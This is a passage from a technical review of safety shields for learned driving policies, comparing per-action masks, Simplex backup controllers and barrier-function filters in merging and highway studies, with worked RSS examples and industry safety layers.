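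Their tests used grid worlds, a small Pacman, the Atari game Seaquest and a robot simulator, with no road traffic. In the small tasks, the new method met the required safety level in almost every case, while the other methods were less reliable. When all the probabilities were known, it also earned more reward in four tasks than the risk-budget shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose policy must declare a budget for every possible next state. Recovery RL differs from the new method in both its update and its definition of the safe region, so comparing them does not show how much the update alone contributed. The shield also stays on after training, so the tests do not show how the task policy would behave without it.

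### Fading the shield out, or adding it only at the end

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing a shield gradually by applying it with a probability that shrinks over time. At a probability of 0.9, about one unsafe action in ten goes through, so the agent experiences the consequences while the shield still prevents most of the damage. The method is meant for shields that are stricter than necessary, where breaking the rule causes only minor problems.

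If the car will always have a shield on the road, dependence is less of a problem, and the designer can train without one and add it only for deployment. In the tests by Ferlez and colleagues, the policy trained without the filter finished every drive and hit nobody when the filter was on. Even the policy trained without pedestrians hit one in only one of its 200 drives. The plain network in the highway study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff also completed more drives when the shield was added only after training.

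Adding the shield only after training has its own drawback when the shield forbids actions that the policy has learned to rely on, as the counterexample by Kalweit and colleagues shows. It also confines training to a simulator, because an unshielded learner on a real street would have to crash to learn the penalty for crashing.

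## Handing control to a backup controller or checking every action

Most of the shields described so far overrule one decision and let the policy make the next. The Simplex architecture takes control away for longer. It has a learned controller, a backup controller that is simple enough to trust, and a monitor. When the monitor detects a critical situation, the backup controller drives until the danger has passed. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this design to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. Like those new controllers, a learned driving policy usually performs better than the simple controller but has no safety guarantee.

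The monitor needs one condition for switching to the backup controller and a stricter one for switching back. If both were the same, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary. There is no general rule for setting these conditions, so a designer has to work them out for each use. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also checks the actions that the learned controller proposes, which makes the design similar to action replacement. The main difference is then which controller makes the next decision.

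### One cut-in under both designs

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s when a car travelling at 22 m/s moves in from the left lane, 30 metres ahead. With the earlier RSS values (a response time of 0.5 seconds, and braking at 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead), the required gap is 41 metres. The monitor checks the gap every half second. If the gap is shorter than RSS requires, it hands control to the backup controller, which brakes at 6 m/s². It gives control back when the gap is at least 10 metres longer than required.

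| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Required gap | Who drives next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 30 m | 41 m | Backup, braking |
| 0.5 s | 22 m/s | 29 m | 27 m | Backup, braking |
| 1 s | 19 m/s | 30 m | 15 m | Policy, accelerating |
| 1.5 s | 20.5 m/s | 31 m | 21 m | Policy, accelerating |
| 2 s | 22 m/s | 32 m | 27 m | Policy, keeping speed |

The gap is already long enough after half a second, but only by 2 metres. If the policy regained control at that point and accelerated at 3 m/s², the required gap would grow to 34 metres and the backup would have to take over again at 1 second. The stricter condition gives the policy room to match the other car's speed without another takeover.

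In the same cut-in, a per-action shield using the RSS mask removes "faster" and "keep speed" but allows "slower" and, if the gaps in the left lane are long enough, "left". The policy can therefore overtake without braking, which it can't do while the backup is driving. But until the ego vehicle has left the lane, it is closer to the car ahead than RSS permits, so hard braking by that car could still cause a crash. If "slower" is the only option and brakes at just 2 m/s², as in the mask by He and colleagues, the gap takes 1.5 seconds to become long enough again.

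Either design can act too late. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has moved in, the ego vehicle needs 22 of its 30 metres to avoid a crash if it brakes at once, but 34 metres if it brakes half a second later.

### What has to be proved

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) puts RSS rules into a Simplex design and proves the design safe. An RSS condition, such as a minimum gap, determines when the monitor switches to the backup controller, which carries out the response RSS requires.

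Their proof treats the main controller as a black box. It has to establish three things:

- If the backup starts while its condition holds, it avoids a collision, provided other cars stay within the assumed limits.
- When the monitor interrupts the main controller, the backup can still start safely. The monitor therefore takes over while a small margin remains.
- Control returns only in a situation where the main controller may drive. A larger margin for handing back ensures this.

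A per-action shield instead requires a proof that every permitted action leads to a state that also has a safe action. Set-based prediction meets this requirement by storing fail-safe plans.

A safe Simplex car could still switch between its main and backup controllers forever without reaching its destination. Eberhart and colleagues propose either counting the switches and having the backup finish the task once they reach a limit, or using a timer that makes the backup drive for a minimum period each time and keep control permanently after a deadline. Both remedies reduce the performance gained from the main controller.

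Eberhart and colleagues also stacked two backups for a car that has to pull over onto the hard shoulder. The first backup can bring the car to a chosen stopping place, but its proof assumes that other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a second backup takes over and only prevents a collision. Its guarantee assumes that nobody hits the ego vehicle from behind.

In simulations, the main controller was a research planner from Mazda that generated many candidate paths and picked the one with the lowest cost. There were no collisions, and the ego vehicle reached its stopping place whenever the other cars did not brake. In one run, a car ahead braked for half a second while the ego vehicle was accelerating to merge. The second backup slowed the ego vehicle down, then returned control to the first, which completed the merge. In another run, the car ahead braked for two seconds,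 and the first backup selected a merge behind the neighbouring car instead. The planner was not learned, but the proof does not depend on how the main controller works.

### Takeover and per-action checking in CARLA

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (June 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Its per-action shield, from Mirchevska and colleagues, executes the highest-scored action that passes the safety check. Its takeover design hands control to the Intelligent Driver Model when the policy behaves unsafely. The comparison also includes a plain deep Q-network, a Lagrangian penalty method, and two versions of the researchers' own approach.

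The researchers built two-lane, three-lane, merging and exiting scenarios in CARLA, with each drive lasting up to 40 seconds. The program read every car's exact position and speed from the simulator, so sensor errors never affected a shield's gap measurements. The ego vehicle's top speed was 10 m/s, and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, which is slow for a highway. At 10 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 8 metres.

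In the adversarial tests, a car in the next lane could force its way in when the ego vehicle came close. The probability was 1 in 9 for aggressive drivers, 1 in 27 for cautious ones and zero for normal ones, and each car could do this at most once per drive.

The researchers' own method uses a table of safe actions and eleven deep Q-networks. The first network chooses among "faster", "keep speed", "slower" and "change lane". If its choice fails the check, a network trained without that action chooses from the other three, and if that choice fails, a third network chooses from the remaining two. Each network therefore learns the values of only the actions it can take. The masked learning target by Kalweit and colleagues has the same purpose. The reward is proportional to speed while the distances are safe and zero otherwise, with additional terms for merging and exiting.

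This method also includes a set of rules the researchers call mapping. When another car is close to the line between two lanes, the mapping counts it as being in both. The researchers added the same rules to the ordinary per-action shield as a separate comparison. These are the shares of test drives without a collision:

| Test | Plain network | Lagrangian | Takeover | Per-action | Per-action with mapping | Eleven networks |
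|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 89.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 48.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 5.0% | 37.9% | 78.1% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 62.0% | 48.7% | 85.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 27.5% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

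The standard test was 100 drives per condition, repeated ten times for the merging, exiting and three-lane scenarios. The two-lane figures must also combine several sets of drives, because 100 drives cannot produce a rate of 89.1%. Even with only 100 drives, the difference between 38.0% and 78.1% would be far too large to be chance variation in the tests, though training the policies again might change it.

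The next table shows how often the car completed its merge or took its exit:

| Test | Plain network | Lagrangian | Takeover | Per-action | Per-action with mapping | Eleven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 59.3% | 57.1% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| Exiting | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 50.2% | 80.2% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 73.7% | 81.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
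| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 17.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 53.4% | 47.6% | 81.5% |

With the takeover design, the car avoided collisions in 97.8% of the ordinary exit drives but took the exit in only 0.1%. A likely reason is that the Intelligent Driver Model controls only speed, so it cannot change lanes. The per-action shield still let the policy change lanes.

Some of the merging figures are hard to reconcile. The takeover design completed 89.3% of merges, but only 48.2% of its drives were collision-free, so many drives must have counted as both a success and a crash. It also had fewer collisions when the test included forced cut-ins than when it didn't. The 48.2% figure is therefore weak evidence against takeover designs in general.

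The researchers write that their method remains collision-free in training and deployment, but their table shows that it crashed in about 5% to 7% of drives in the adversarial tests. On three lanes, it had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4% of drives with forced cut-ins.

### Why the order reverses

With forced cut-ins on two lanes, the takeover design did much better than the per-action shield, possibly because a car-following model always brakes for a car close ahead, while a per-action shield can rule out braking. Like the mask by He and colleagues, the table of safe actions forbids "slower" when the car behind is too close, so "keep speed" can be the only action left. If the ordinary per-action shield used the same rules, a cut-in in dense traffic could force the vehicle to continue at full speed towards the car ahead.

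Judging by the other results, the per-action shield probably did badly because it assigned a car to its new lane too late during a cut-in. With mapping, it avoided collisions in 87.5% of these drives, more than the takeover design. When the researchers removed the mapping from their own method, its rate fell from 92.9% to 37.7%, close to the ordinary per-action shield's 38.0%. The mapping also changes how the ego vehicle picks a lane when it is between two, so earlier detection of cut-ins may not explain the whole difference.

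Using mapping without the extra networks that replace unsafe actions, the method avoided collisions in only 38.8% of drives. Replacing its special reward had a smaller effect, leaving the collision-avoidance rate at 87.1%.

With forced cut-ins, the takeover design avoided collisions more often than the per-action shield in exit training but less often in two-lane training. In exit training, 91.8% of its episodes were free of collisions, compared with 19.9% for the shield. In two-lane training, the figures were 46.9% and 75.5%. The comparison tested only one simple backup controller, and one that can steer might do better at merges and exits.

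How well a backup works also depends on the information it has. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), CARLA's Traffic Manager takes over from a learned driver that uses images and text. The Traffic Manager has a detailed map and the true state of every other vehicle, which no real car would have.

### Why a per-action shield also needs a backup plan

A per-action shield can reach a state in which no action passes. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports this problem with a filter based on a control barrier function, which measures a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest car, and limits how quickly it may shrink. The filter chooses controls that respect this limit and are as close as possible to the policy's proposal. In the study's tests, the filter reduced safety violations but did worse than a Simplex design, and close to the safety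 boundary it often found no solution.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain how this happens. The usual condition looks only at the next step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

Here λ is the share of the margin that the car may use up in one step, not the risk threshold of a probabilistic shield. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h, with λ = 0.1 and ten decisions per second. The car covers 1.4 metres per step, so it may keep its speed until the margin is 14 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop. Every step up to that point has satisfied the condition, but the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking.

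Xu and colleagues replace h with a backup value B. To calculate it, the filter predicts what would happen if every car braked to a standstill along its route, and takes the smallest margin along the way. The new condition is

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now).

If B is not negative, at least one control is always permitted, because the car can start braking. The same induction applies to a car with a stored fail-safe plan, but the filter can correct the policy slightly instead of switching straight to full braking.

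The filters were tested on ten policies that crashed often, using maps of a roundabout with 16 cars and an intersection with 12. Each filter had 60 one-minute simulated runs. The table gives some of the results. A fallback means that a car switched to its braking plan.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | n/a | 0.87 |
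| One-step condition | 0.61 | n/a | 0.91 |
| Accept the action or brake | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup value | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The last two rows give a better-controlled comparison of a handover and a small correction than the CARLA study does, because both filters use the same model and the same braking plan. Both filters prevented all collisions, and about the same number of cars reached their exits with each. The correcting filter used the braking plan only about one-twentieth as often as the handover filter.

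Small corrections can still make for an uncomfortable ride. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes; a switch from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 6 m/s² within a tenth of a second produces a jerk of 90 m/s³. Xu and colleagues compared their filtered policies with 1,264 recorded drivers at a German roundabout, who drove 115 km in total. The policies had no collisions and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. But neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk, and the policies' typical jerk was 3.66 m/s³, about four times the human drivers' 0.94 m/s³.

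This guarantee requires every car to cooperate. Xu and colleagues replaced all the recorded drivers with controlled cars that shared their positions and routes without delay. The braking prediction also assumes that the other cars can brake to a stop when the ego vehicle does. A human driver who continues into the junction would break this assumption. The test included no pedestrians or cyclists.

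The policies saved most of their time by entering the roundabout in front of cars that had right of way. They had a 50% chance of going first when the circulating car was 1.39 seconds away, compared with 3.89 seconds for the human drivers. The filter permits this because it checks for collisions but not right of way, so the circulating car may have to brake.

### Learned drivers and safety layers on the road

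Companies developing automated cars also combine learned driving with separate safety software. Waymo's robotaxis use something similar to a per-action shield. A generative model proposes trajectories and a separate layer in the car verifies them, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop".

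Waymo's safety layer is itself built with AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is much harder to verify than the simple monitors and braking rules in Eberhart and colleagues' proofs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and the article presents relying on a single end-to-end model as a risk.

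NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver must still supervise the car. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, the company describes an end-to-end AI system that does the main driving and a conventional safety system that runs in parallel. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes the same pairing for a car intended for future robotaxi services.

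At an industry meeting in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a design in which the conventional system and a learned reasoning system each produce a trajectory (Nikkei Business, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). An arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. The conventional system thus always provides an alternative plan, whereas an action mask can only remove options.

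Mobileye, where RSS originated, uses the rules alongside learned components. Mobileye's *Compound AI* presents RSS as a set of safety principles that the system does not need to learn. For redundancy, the company designed its Primary-Guardian-Fallback method so that a failure requires at least two subsystems to go wrong. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a 2025 talk, the company does not brake whenever the camera, radar or lidar signals a need to, because using three sensors this way would make unnecessary braking about three times as likely. A backup that takes over too readily has the same drawback.

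The published results reveal little about what the safety layers contribute. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles and says its data show that its cars make roads safer, but these results are for the whole system. The CLA earned a five-star Euro NCAP rating, partly for its active safety features, but the rating does not measure how well the conventional system catches mistakes by the learned one. In May 2026, Mobileye announced in *AV Safety* that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for driverless operation. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, the European robotaxi, van and truck projects that use NVIDIA's platform had not yet become full commercial services on public roads by late October 2026.

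Neither Waymo's ten lessons nor NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software gives an intervention rate. To estimate how many crashes a safety layer prevents, a company could record each rejected trajectory and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it.

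## Merging into dense traffic when the shield is too cautious

A car can wait for a long gap before overtaking, but on an on-ramp it has to merge before its lane ends. Suppose 1,800 cars an hour pass in the right lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h). One passes every two seconds, so they are 30 metres apart from front to front. If each car is 5 metres long, the gaps between them are 25 metres.

The ego vehicle wants to enter one of these gaps at the same speed. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking rates of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the RSS formula gives

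7.5 + 0.4 + 22.7 − 14.1 = 16.5 metres.

The ego vehicle needs this distance both ahead and behind. Including its own length, it needs a gap of 38 metres, so the shield blocks merging into any gap of average length.

Changing the entry speed doesn't help enough. The shortest gap the shield accepts is 30.5 metres, at an entry speed of 9 m/s, and the car behind then has to slow down. Gaps are still too short in faster traffic. At 25 m/s, the same flow leaves gaps of 45 metres, but the ego vehicle needs 70.

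Human drivers can merge in such traffic because they accept shorter distances. Schester (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites research in which most drivers preferred a time gap of at least 0.6 seconds, which is 9 metres at 15 m/s. A driver who keeps 9 metres from the cars ahead and behind needs a 23-metre opening, and the average gap is at least that long.

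### What happens on the ramp

Real gaps vary, so some are long enough. Suppose the time between the front of one car and the front of the next is 1 second plus a random, exponentially distributed amount that averages another second. About 15% of the gaps are then 38 metres or longer. But a ramp car that matches the speed of the traffic stays beside the same gap and has to slow down to reach another one.

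At 10 m/s, a new gap comes alongside about every six seconds, and roughly one in four is long enough for a merge at that speed. The car covers a 100-metre merging lane in ten seconds, so it can try two or three gaps. It has about an even chance of reaching the end of the lane without finding one that is long enough.

If the ego vehicle stops before merging, the merge becomes much harder. While it accelerates from a standstill to 15 m/s at 3 m/s², a car behind it travelling at a constant 15 m/s gets 37.5 metres closer. The ego vehicle therefore needs 54 metres behind it to avoid making that driver brake. Only about one gap in 26 is long enough, so the average wait is close to a minute.

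The ego vehicle could also merge slowly and make the traffic behind it brake, or wait for another driver to make room. A shield that ignores interaction between vehicles can't account for the possibility that a driver will make room.

### Which vetoes prevent a crash

A shield can block many merges without preventing many crashes. Suppose a policy without a shield crashes in 2 of 100 drives. When the policy repeats those drives from the same starting positions with a shield, the shield blocks at least one merge attempt in 30 of them. At most 2 of those 30 drives would have crashed without the shield, so at least 28 would have ended safely anyway.

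To find out which vetoes were necessary, researchers could save the simulator's state at each veto and run the simulation from there twice, once with the replacement action and once with the blocked one. They could then count how often the blocked action led to a collision, how often it only made another driver brake hard, and how often it did neither.

Almost every veto will look unnecessary if the simulated car behind always brakes in time, as it nearly always does under the Intelligent Driver Model. The study should therefore simulate what follows each blocked action many times with different drivers, including some who react late or speed up, to estimate the probability of a collision. Under a threshold of λ = 0.9999, vetoing a merge with a 1% collision risk is justified, even though about 99 of 100 simulations end without a collision.

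The study should also count repeated vetoes during one merge attempt as a single event. Otherwise, a policy that selects "left" twice a second for ten seconds adds 20 vetoes to the count. The continuation with the replacement action has to run until the car has merged or given up, because an unnecessary veto can lead to a crash later, for instance when the car stops at the end of the ramp.

### Lower costs without fewer crashes

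Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, tested a merging shield in highway-env. The merging zone is 70 metres long, and all vehicles start at 17 to 27 m/s. The policy chooses one of the usual five actions twice a second. A motion planner first computes where the action would take the ego vehicle, and the shield then applies these rules:

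- "Left" becomes "slower" if the ego vehicle would end up on a stretch of road that another car is about to cover at its present speed.
- "Faster" and "keep speed" become "slower" if the ego vehicle would remain beside a car in the target lane.
- "Right" becomes "keep speed" once the ego vehicle has merged.

Only the first rule checks for a collision. The second helps the car find another opening, and the third prevents a pointless manoeuvre. The shield assumes that other cars keep their speed, so it can accept gaps that a worst-case rule would reject.

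Li and colleagues added the shield to a learner with a cost constraint, a Lagrangian method that limits the expected total cost of a drive. Costs arise from collisions, risky situations and unnecessary decisions. The researchers trained each version in medium-density traffic and tested it in 400 episodes at each of three densities. These are the results for high density:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Time to merge |
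|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint or shield | 94.5% | 1.0% | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
| Cost constraint | 97.2% | 0.3% | 0.23 | 12.08 s |
| Constraint and shield | 98.3% | 1.0% | 0.02 | 12.33 s |
| Constraint, shield and multi-step learning | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.02 | 11.87 s |

The shield did not reduce collisions. The rates correspond to about one crash without it and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it cut the average cost by more than 90% and added only a quarter of a second to the merge. The last version, which computes its learning targets from several steps of rewards and costs instead of one, merged faster than the agent without the shield.

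Much of the reduction in cost follows from how the study defines cost. Staying beside a car in the target lane counts as a risky situation, and the shield replaces actions that would keep the ego vehicle there. An episode also counts as a success only if its total cost stays below 0.5, so the success rate partly measures cost too. Li and colleagues' proof that the shield lowers the expected cost assumes that each replacement action has a lower cost than the original.

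A policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the policy directly, did just as well in high-density traffic without the constraint or the shield. It succeeded in 99.5% of episodes with a collision rate of 0.3%, though it took 12.36 seconds to merge. In medium-density traffic, its collision rate was 1.8%, compared with 0.5% for the full method.

The traffic's density is also unclear. Under the study's spacing formula, cars start further apart in "high-density" traffic than in "low-density" traffic. Most of the learners did worst in the traffic labelled high-density, so the formula may contain a mistake. Without a reliable gap length, these success rates don't show how the shield would cope with gaps of 25 metres.

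### Connected cars that make room

A shield can be less cautious about other cars if they share their plans. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) simulated a highway on which every car is automated and reports its position and speed without delay. Each car has its own shield, which keeps it at least half a second behind the car ahead. The shield permits a lane change only if the gaps in the target lane also meet this limit. It repeats the check during the manoeuvre and steers the car back if the gap becomes too short.

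Even though the cars communicate, this shield assumes that the others will do the worst they can. Hegde and Bouroche tested it on a merging section of 100 metres, in 100 episodes for each traffic level:

| Traffic | Shield | Average speed | Average number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 2 to 6 cars | No | 27.70 m/s | 6.3 |
| | Yes | 28.36 m/s | 0 |
| Moderate, 4 to 8 cars | No | 27.32 m/s | 5 |
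| | Yes | 26.54 m/s | 0 |

The shield prevented all crashes with little effect on speed. But the comparison does not include the share of cars that merged. The researchers also left out traffic with more than eight cars because it might not offer enough opportunities for safe lane changes.

In *A Collaborative Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changes*, Hegde and Bouroche (2026) then tested 7 to 11 cars on a similar road. With the worst-case shield, only about half of the ramp cars merged. Their new shield uses the speeds that the other cars' shields have already approved instead of assuming the worst. A car in the main lane treats a car that has started to merge ahead of it as its new leader and slows down to make room. The merging car accounts for the cars ahead in both lanes.

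The cars must choose their speeds one after another, so no car can depend on the decision of a car that is waiting for it. To avoid such a deadlock, the merging car still makes worst-case assumptions about the car behind it in the target lane. It therefore needs a safe gap before it can start merging, and cooperation helps it only after that.

The researchers also changed the reward. They removed the collision penalty, since the shield already prevents collisions, and rewarded short distances to the car ahead. The table shows averages over 100 test episodes:

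| Controller | Shortest time gap | Speed | Ramp cars that merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0 s | 26.26 m/s | 76.9% |
| Central priority check | 0 s | 25.83 m/s | 89.1% |
| Worst-case shield | 0.72 s | 21.95 m/s | 52.8% |
| Worst-case shield, new reward | 0.64 s | 23.87 m/s | 70.0% |
| Cooperative shield | 0.59 s | 23.23 m/s | 69.3% |
| Cooperative shield, new reward | 0.59 s | 24.71 m/s | 83.4% |

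Used alone, the new reward and the cooperative shield each raised the share of cars that merged by about 17 percentage points. Half of the improvement therefore came from the reward, which taught the policy to use openings the shield already allowed. A shield can look too cautious when the policy under it keeps unnecessarily long distances.

The time gap of 0 seconds means the first two controllers had collisions, but Hegde and Bouroche do not report how many. The central priority check merged more cars than any shield, so some of the vetoes that kept the remaining cars on the ramp were probably unnecessary, though these totals don't show how many.

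Cars without a shield can also fail to merge. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trained groups of automated cars to merge among simulated human drivers. The method corrects risky policies during training but does not check the cars' actions afterward. With eight to ten cars in the scene, half of them automated, 31% of episodes succeeded and 4.7% ended in a crash. In the remaining 64%, nobody crashed, but at least one ramp car failed to merge. In light traffic, with four to six cars, 88% of episodes succeeded and 2% ended in a crash.

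These success rates are a stricter measure than Hegde and Bouroche's merging percentages, because an episode counts as a success only if every ramp car merges. If four ramp cars each had an independent 83.4% chance of merging, all four would merge in 48% of episodes. Teng and colleagues report an average merging time of 12.7 seconds in dense traffic, counting only successful episodes.

### Replacing a penalty with a shield

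*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* covers a related manoeuvre, joining a platoon, which is a line of automated cars that drive close together at the same speed. The ego vehicle has to move from a lane with mixed traffic into a lane reserved for platoons and end up directly behind the right one. The researchers trained three kinds of policy in SUMO with a penalty for moves that left too little time to collision. They then replaced the penalty with a shield that used the same limits.

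They tested the shield with 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane and between 500 and 2,000 in the mixed lane. The ranges in the table cover these four traffic loads:

| Policy | Success with penalty | Success with shield | Abandoned with shield | Collisions with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Below 90% | 91.6–93.7% | 6.1–8.3% | 0% |
| Double DQN | Below 90% | 95.5–97.1% | 2.8–4.3% | 0% |
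| PPO | Above 97.5% | 94.4–96.9% | 2.8–5.2% | 0–0.1% |

Replacing the penalty with a shield made the two Q-learning policies more successful, but PPO completed slightly fewer joins. With the penalty, the Q-learning policies often failed to join or joined in the wrong position. PPO had already learned to join safely with the penalty, and fewer than 1% of its attempts ended in a collision.

The shield prevented collisions and also blocked a few merges that had previously succeeded in the simulation with less than 2 seconds to collision. Those merges had left little room for error.

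Joins succeeded so often partly because time to collision is a lenient measure. It assumes that two cars at the same speed never collide, however close they are. If the ego vehicle merged at 15 m/s in the opening example, the rule would allow any gap it fits into. At 10 m/s, it would need only 10 metres behind it, compared with 24 metres under RSS. But the rule offers no protection if the car ahead suddenly brakes.

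### When two cars cannot agree who goes first

No shield on a single car can solve every merging conflict. Schester cites an earlier theoretical result showing that when two cars decide without coordinating, no controller can rule out collisions in every situation.

When two cars approach the merge point side by side at the same speed and are too close to it to stop, one has to accelerate and the other has to brake. If both follow the same fixed rule and have equivalent information, they make the same choice and remain side by side.

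Choosing at random reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If each car accelerates or brakes with equal probability, they make the same choice half the time, and the chance that they match in all of five independent attempts is about 3%. A convention that the ramp car always gives way would solve the problem, but it is a form of coordination and works only if both cars follow it.

Merging cars also need enough road. Schester worked out when a collision is unavoidable even if both cars act as well as possible, given that they can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s². The offset is the difference between the two cars' starting positions.

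| Ramp length | Offsets at which a collision is unavoidable |
|---|---|
| 50 m or more | None |
| 40 m | 1 to 2 m |
| 30 m | −1 to 3 m |
| 20 m | −3 to 4 m |
| 10 m | All tested offsets, from −4 to 4 m |

At the speeds in this test, the cars therefore have to settle who goes first about 50 metres before the merge point. A shield that checks only the next action may intervene too late. The taper is the part where the ramp narrows into the highway, and US guidance cited in the study suggests it should be at least 30 metres long in urban areas and 60 metres in rural areas. If a building or barrier hides the other car until the start of a short taper, even perfect decisions may not prevent a crash.

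Schester's learned controllers, which had no shield, came close to these ideal results. With two cars in the main lane, the merging car had no collisions on ramps of 60 metres or longer. However, it could also merge ahead of or behind both cars, which made this easier than entering a continuous stream of traffic. In a scene with more cars, it had no collisions on ramps of 60 to 90 metres but crashed from one starting position on a 100-metre ramp.

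### What it costs to make a shield less cautious

One remedy is to relax the braking assumptions. The table shows how this changes the opening the ego vehicle needs at 15 m/s.

| Assumptions | Distance ahead and behind | Opening needed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the opening example | 16.5 m | 38.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 10.8 m | 26.7 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 11.6 m | 28.3 m |
| Front car brakes no harder than 6 m/s² | 11.8 m | 28.6 m |
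| Response time of 0.3 s, and front car brakes no harder than 6 m/s² | 7.0 m | 18.9 m |

No single change is enough for a gap of 25 metres, but the combination in the last row is. It requires both the ego vehicle and the driver behind to check the traffic and react within 0.3 seconds, which few people can do. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the ego vehicle may lack almost 5 metres of the distance it needs to stop.

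The half-second time gap in the connected-car studies relies on similar assumptions. It gives the same distance as RSS if the rear car reacts within half a second, does not accelerate before braking, and brakes at least as hard as the car ahead. At 25 m/s, the gap is 12.5 metres, compared with 32 metres under the opening example's assumptions. Automated cars that warn each other before braking might meet these conditions. A message delay of 0.2 seconds would add 5 metres to the distance the rear car travels before it reacts.

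Another option is to adjust the accepted risk to the traffic. Li and colleagues set their learner's cost limit according to the traffic density and how much risk the user accepts. For a user with neutral preferences, the limit is large in light traffic, medium in moderate traffic and small in dense traffic, so the policy is most careful when it has the fewest openings. The limit affects only what the policy learns, since the shield's rules stay the same.

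To get more cars off the ramp, a designer would instead have to relax the limit in dense traffic. Lowering λ from 0.9999 to 0.999 increases the permitted risk tenfold. For a commuter who merges twice a day, the limit would rise from about one crash in 14 years to one in 16 months. Most of the extra risk would fall in rush-hour traffic, where a crash can involve many other cars.

A policy can also learn to recognise drivers who are willing to yield. In *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy does this from their recent movements and chooses a mode for the planner, which remains responsible for safety. In the experiments, this made merging faster and more comfortable, without collisions. Because the policy's guess about a driver affects only what the car attempts, a wrong guess can slow the merge but does not remove the safety check.

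If the shield itself relied on other drivers yielding, the car could crash when one didn't, for instance an aggressive driver like those simulated by Cui and colleagues.

Even an unchanged RSS shield can permit a merge if another driver yields slightly. Suppose the driver behind the 25-metre gap slows down at 1 m/s² for three seconds. The gap grows to 29.5 metres, and because that driver is now travelling at 12 m/s, the required opening shrinks from 38 to 29 metres, so the shield permits the merge. The ego vehicle travels 45 metres along the ramp during those three seconds, so it has to start looking for a cooperative driver early.

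## Rule-based checkers over language models that drive

A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns only from situations in its simulator. Since 2023, researchers have also let language models choose the tactical action, hoping that their knowledge from text will help in situations that simulators did not cover. A language model can still choose an unsafe action, so it also needs a shield.

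### From a description of traffic to an action

In *DiLu*, Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested the language model GPT-3.5 as a driver in the highway-env simulator. Once a second, a program wrote out the positions, speeds and accelerations of the ego vehicle and nearby cars, and listed the available actions. GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step and ended its answer with the number of one of the five usual actions. A decoder extracted the number, and the simulator's low-level controller carried out the action. Newer designs often use vision-language models, which take camera images as well as text.

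A language model usually takes seconds to return a single action, whereas a deep Q-network quickly gives every action a value. The language model may also return different actions for the same prompt, may not have been trained in the simulator, and can return an action that does not exist.

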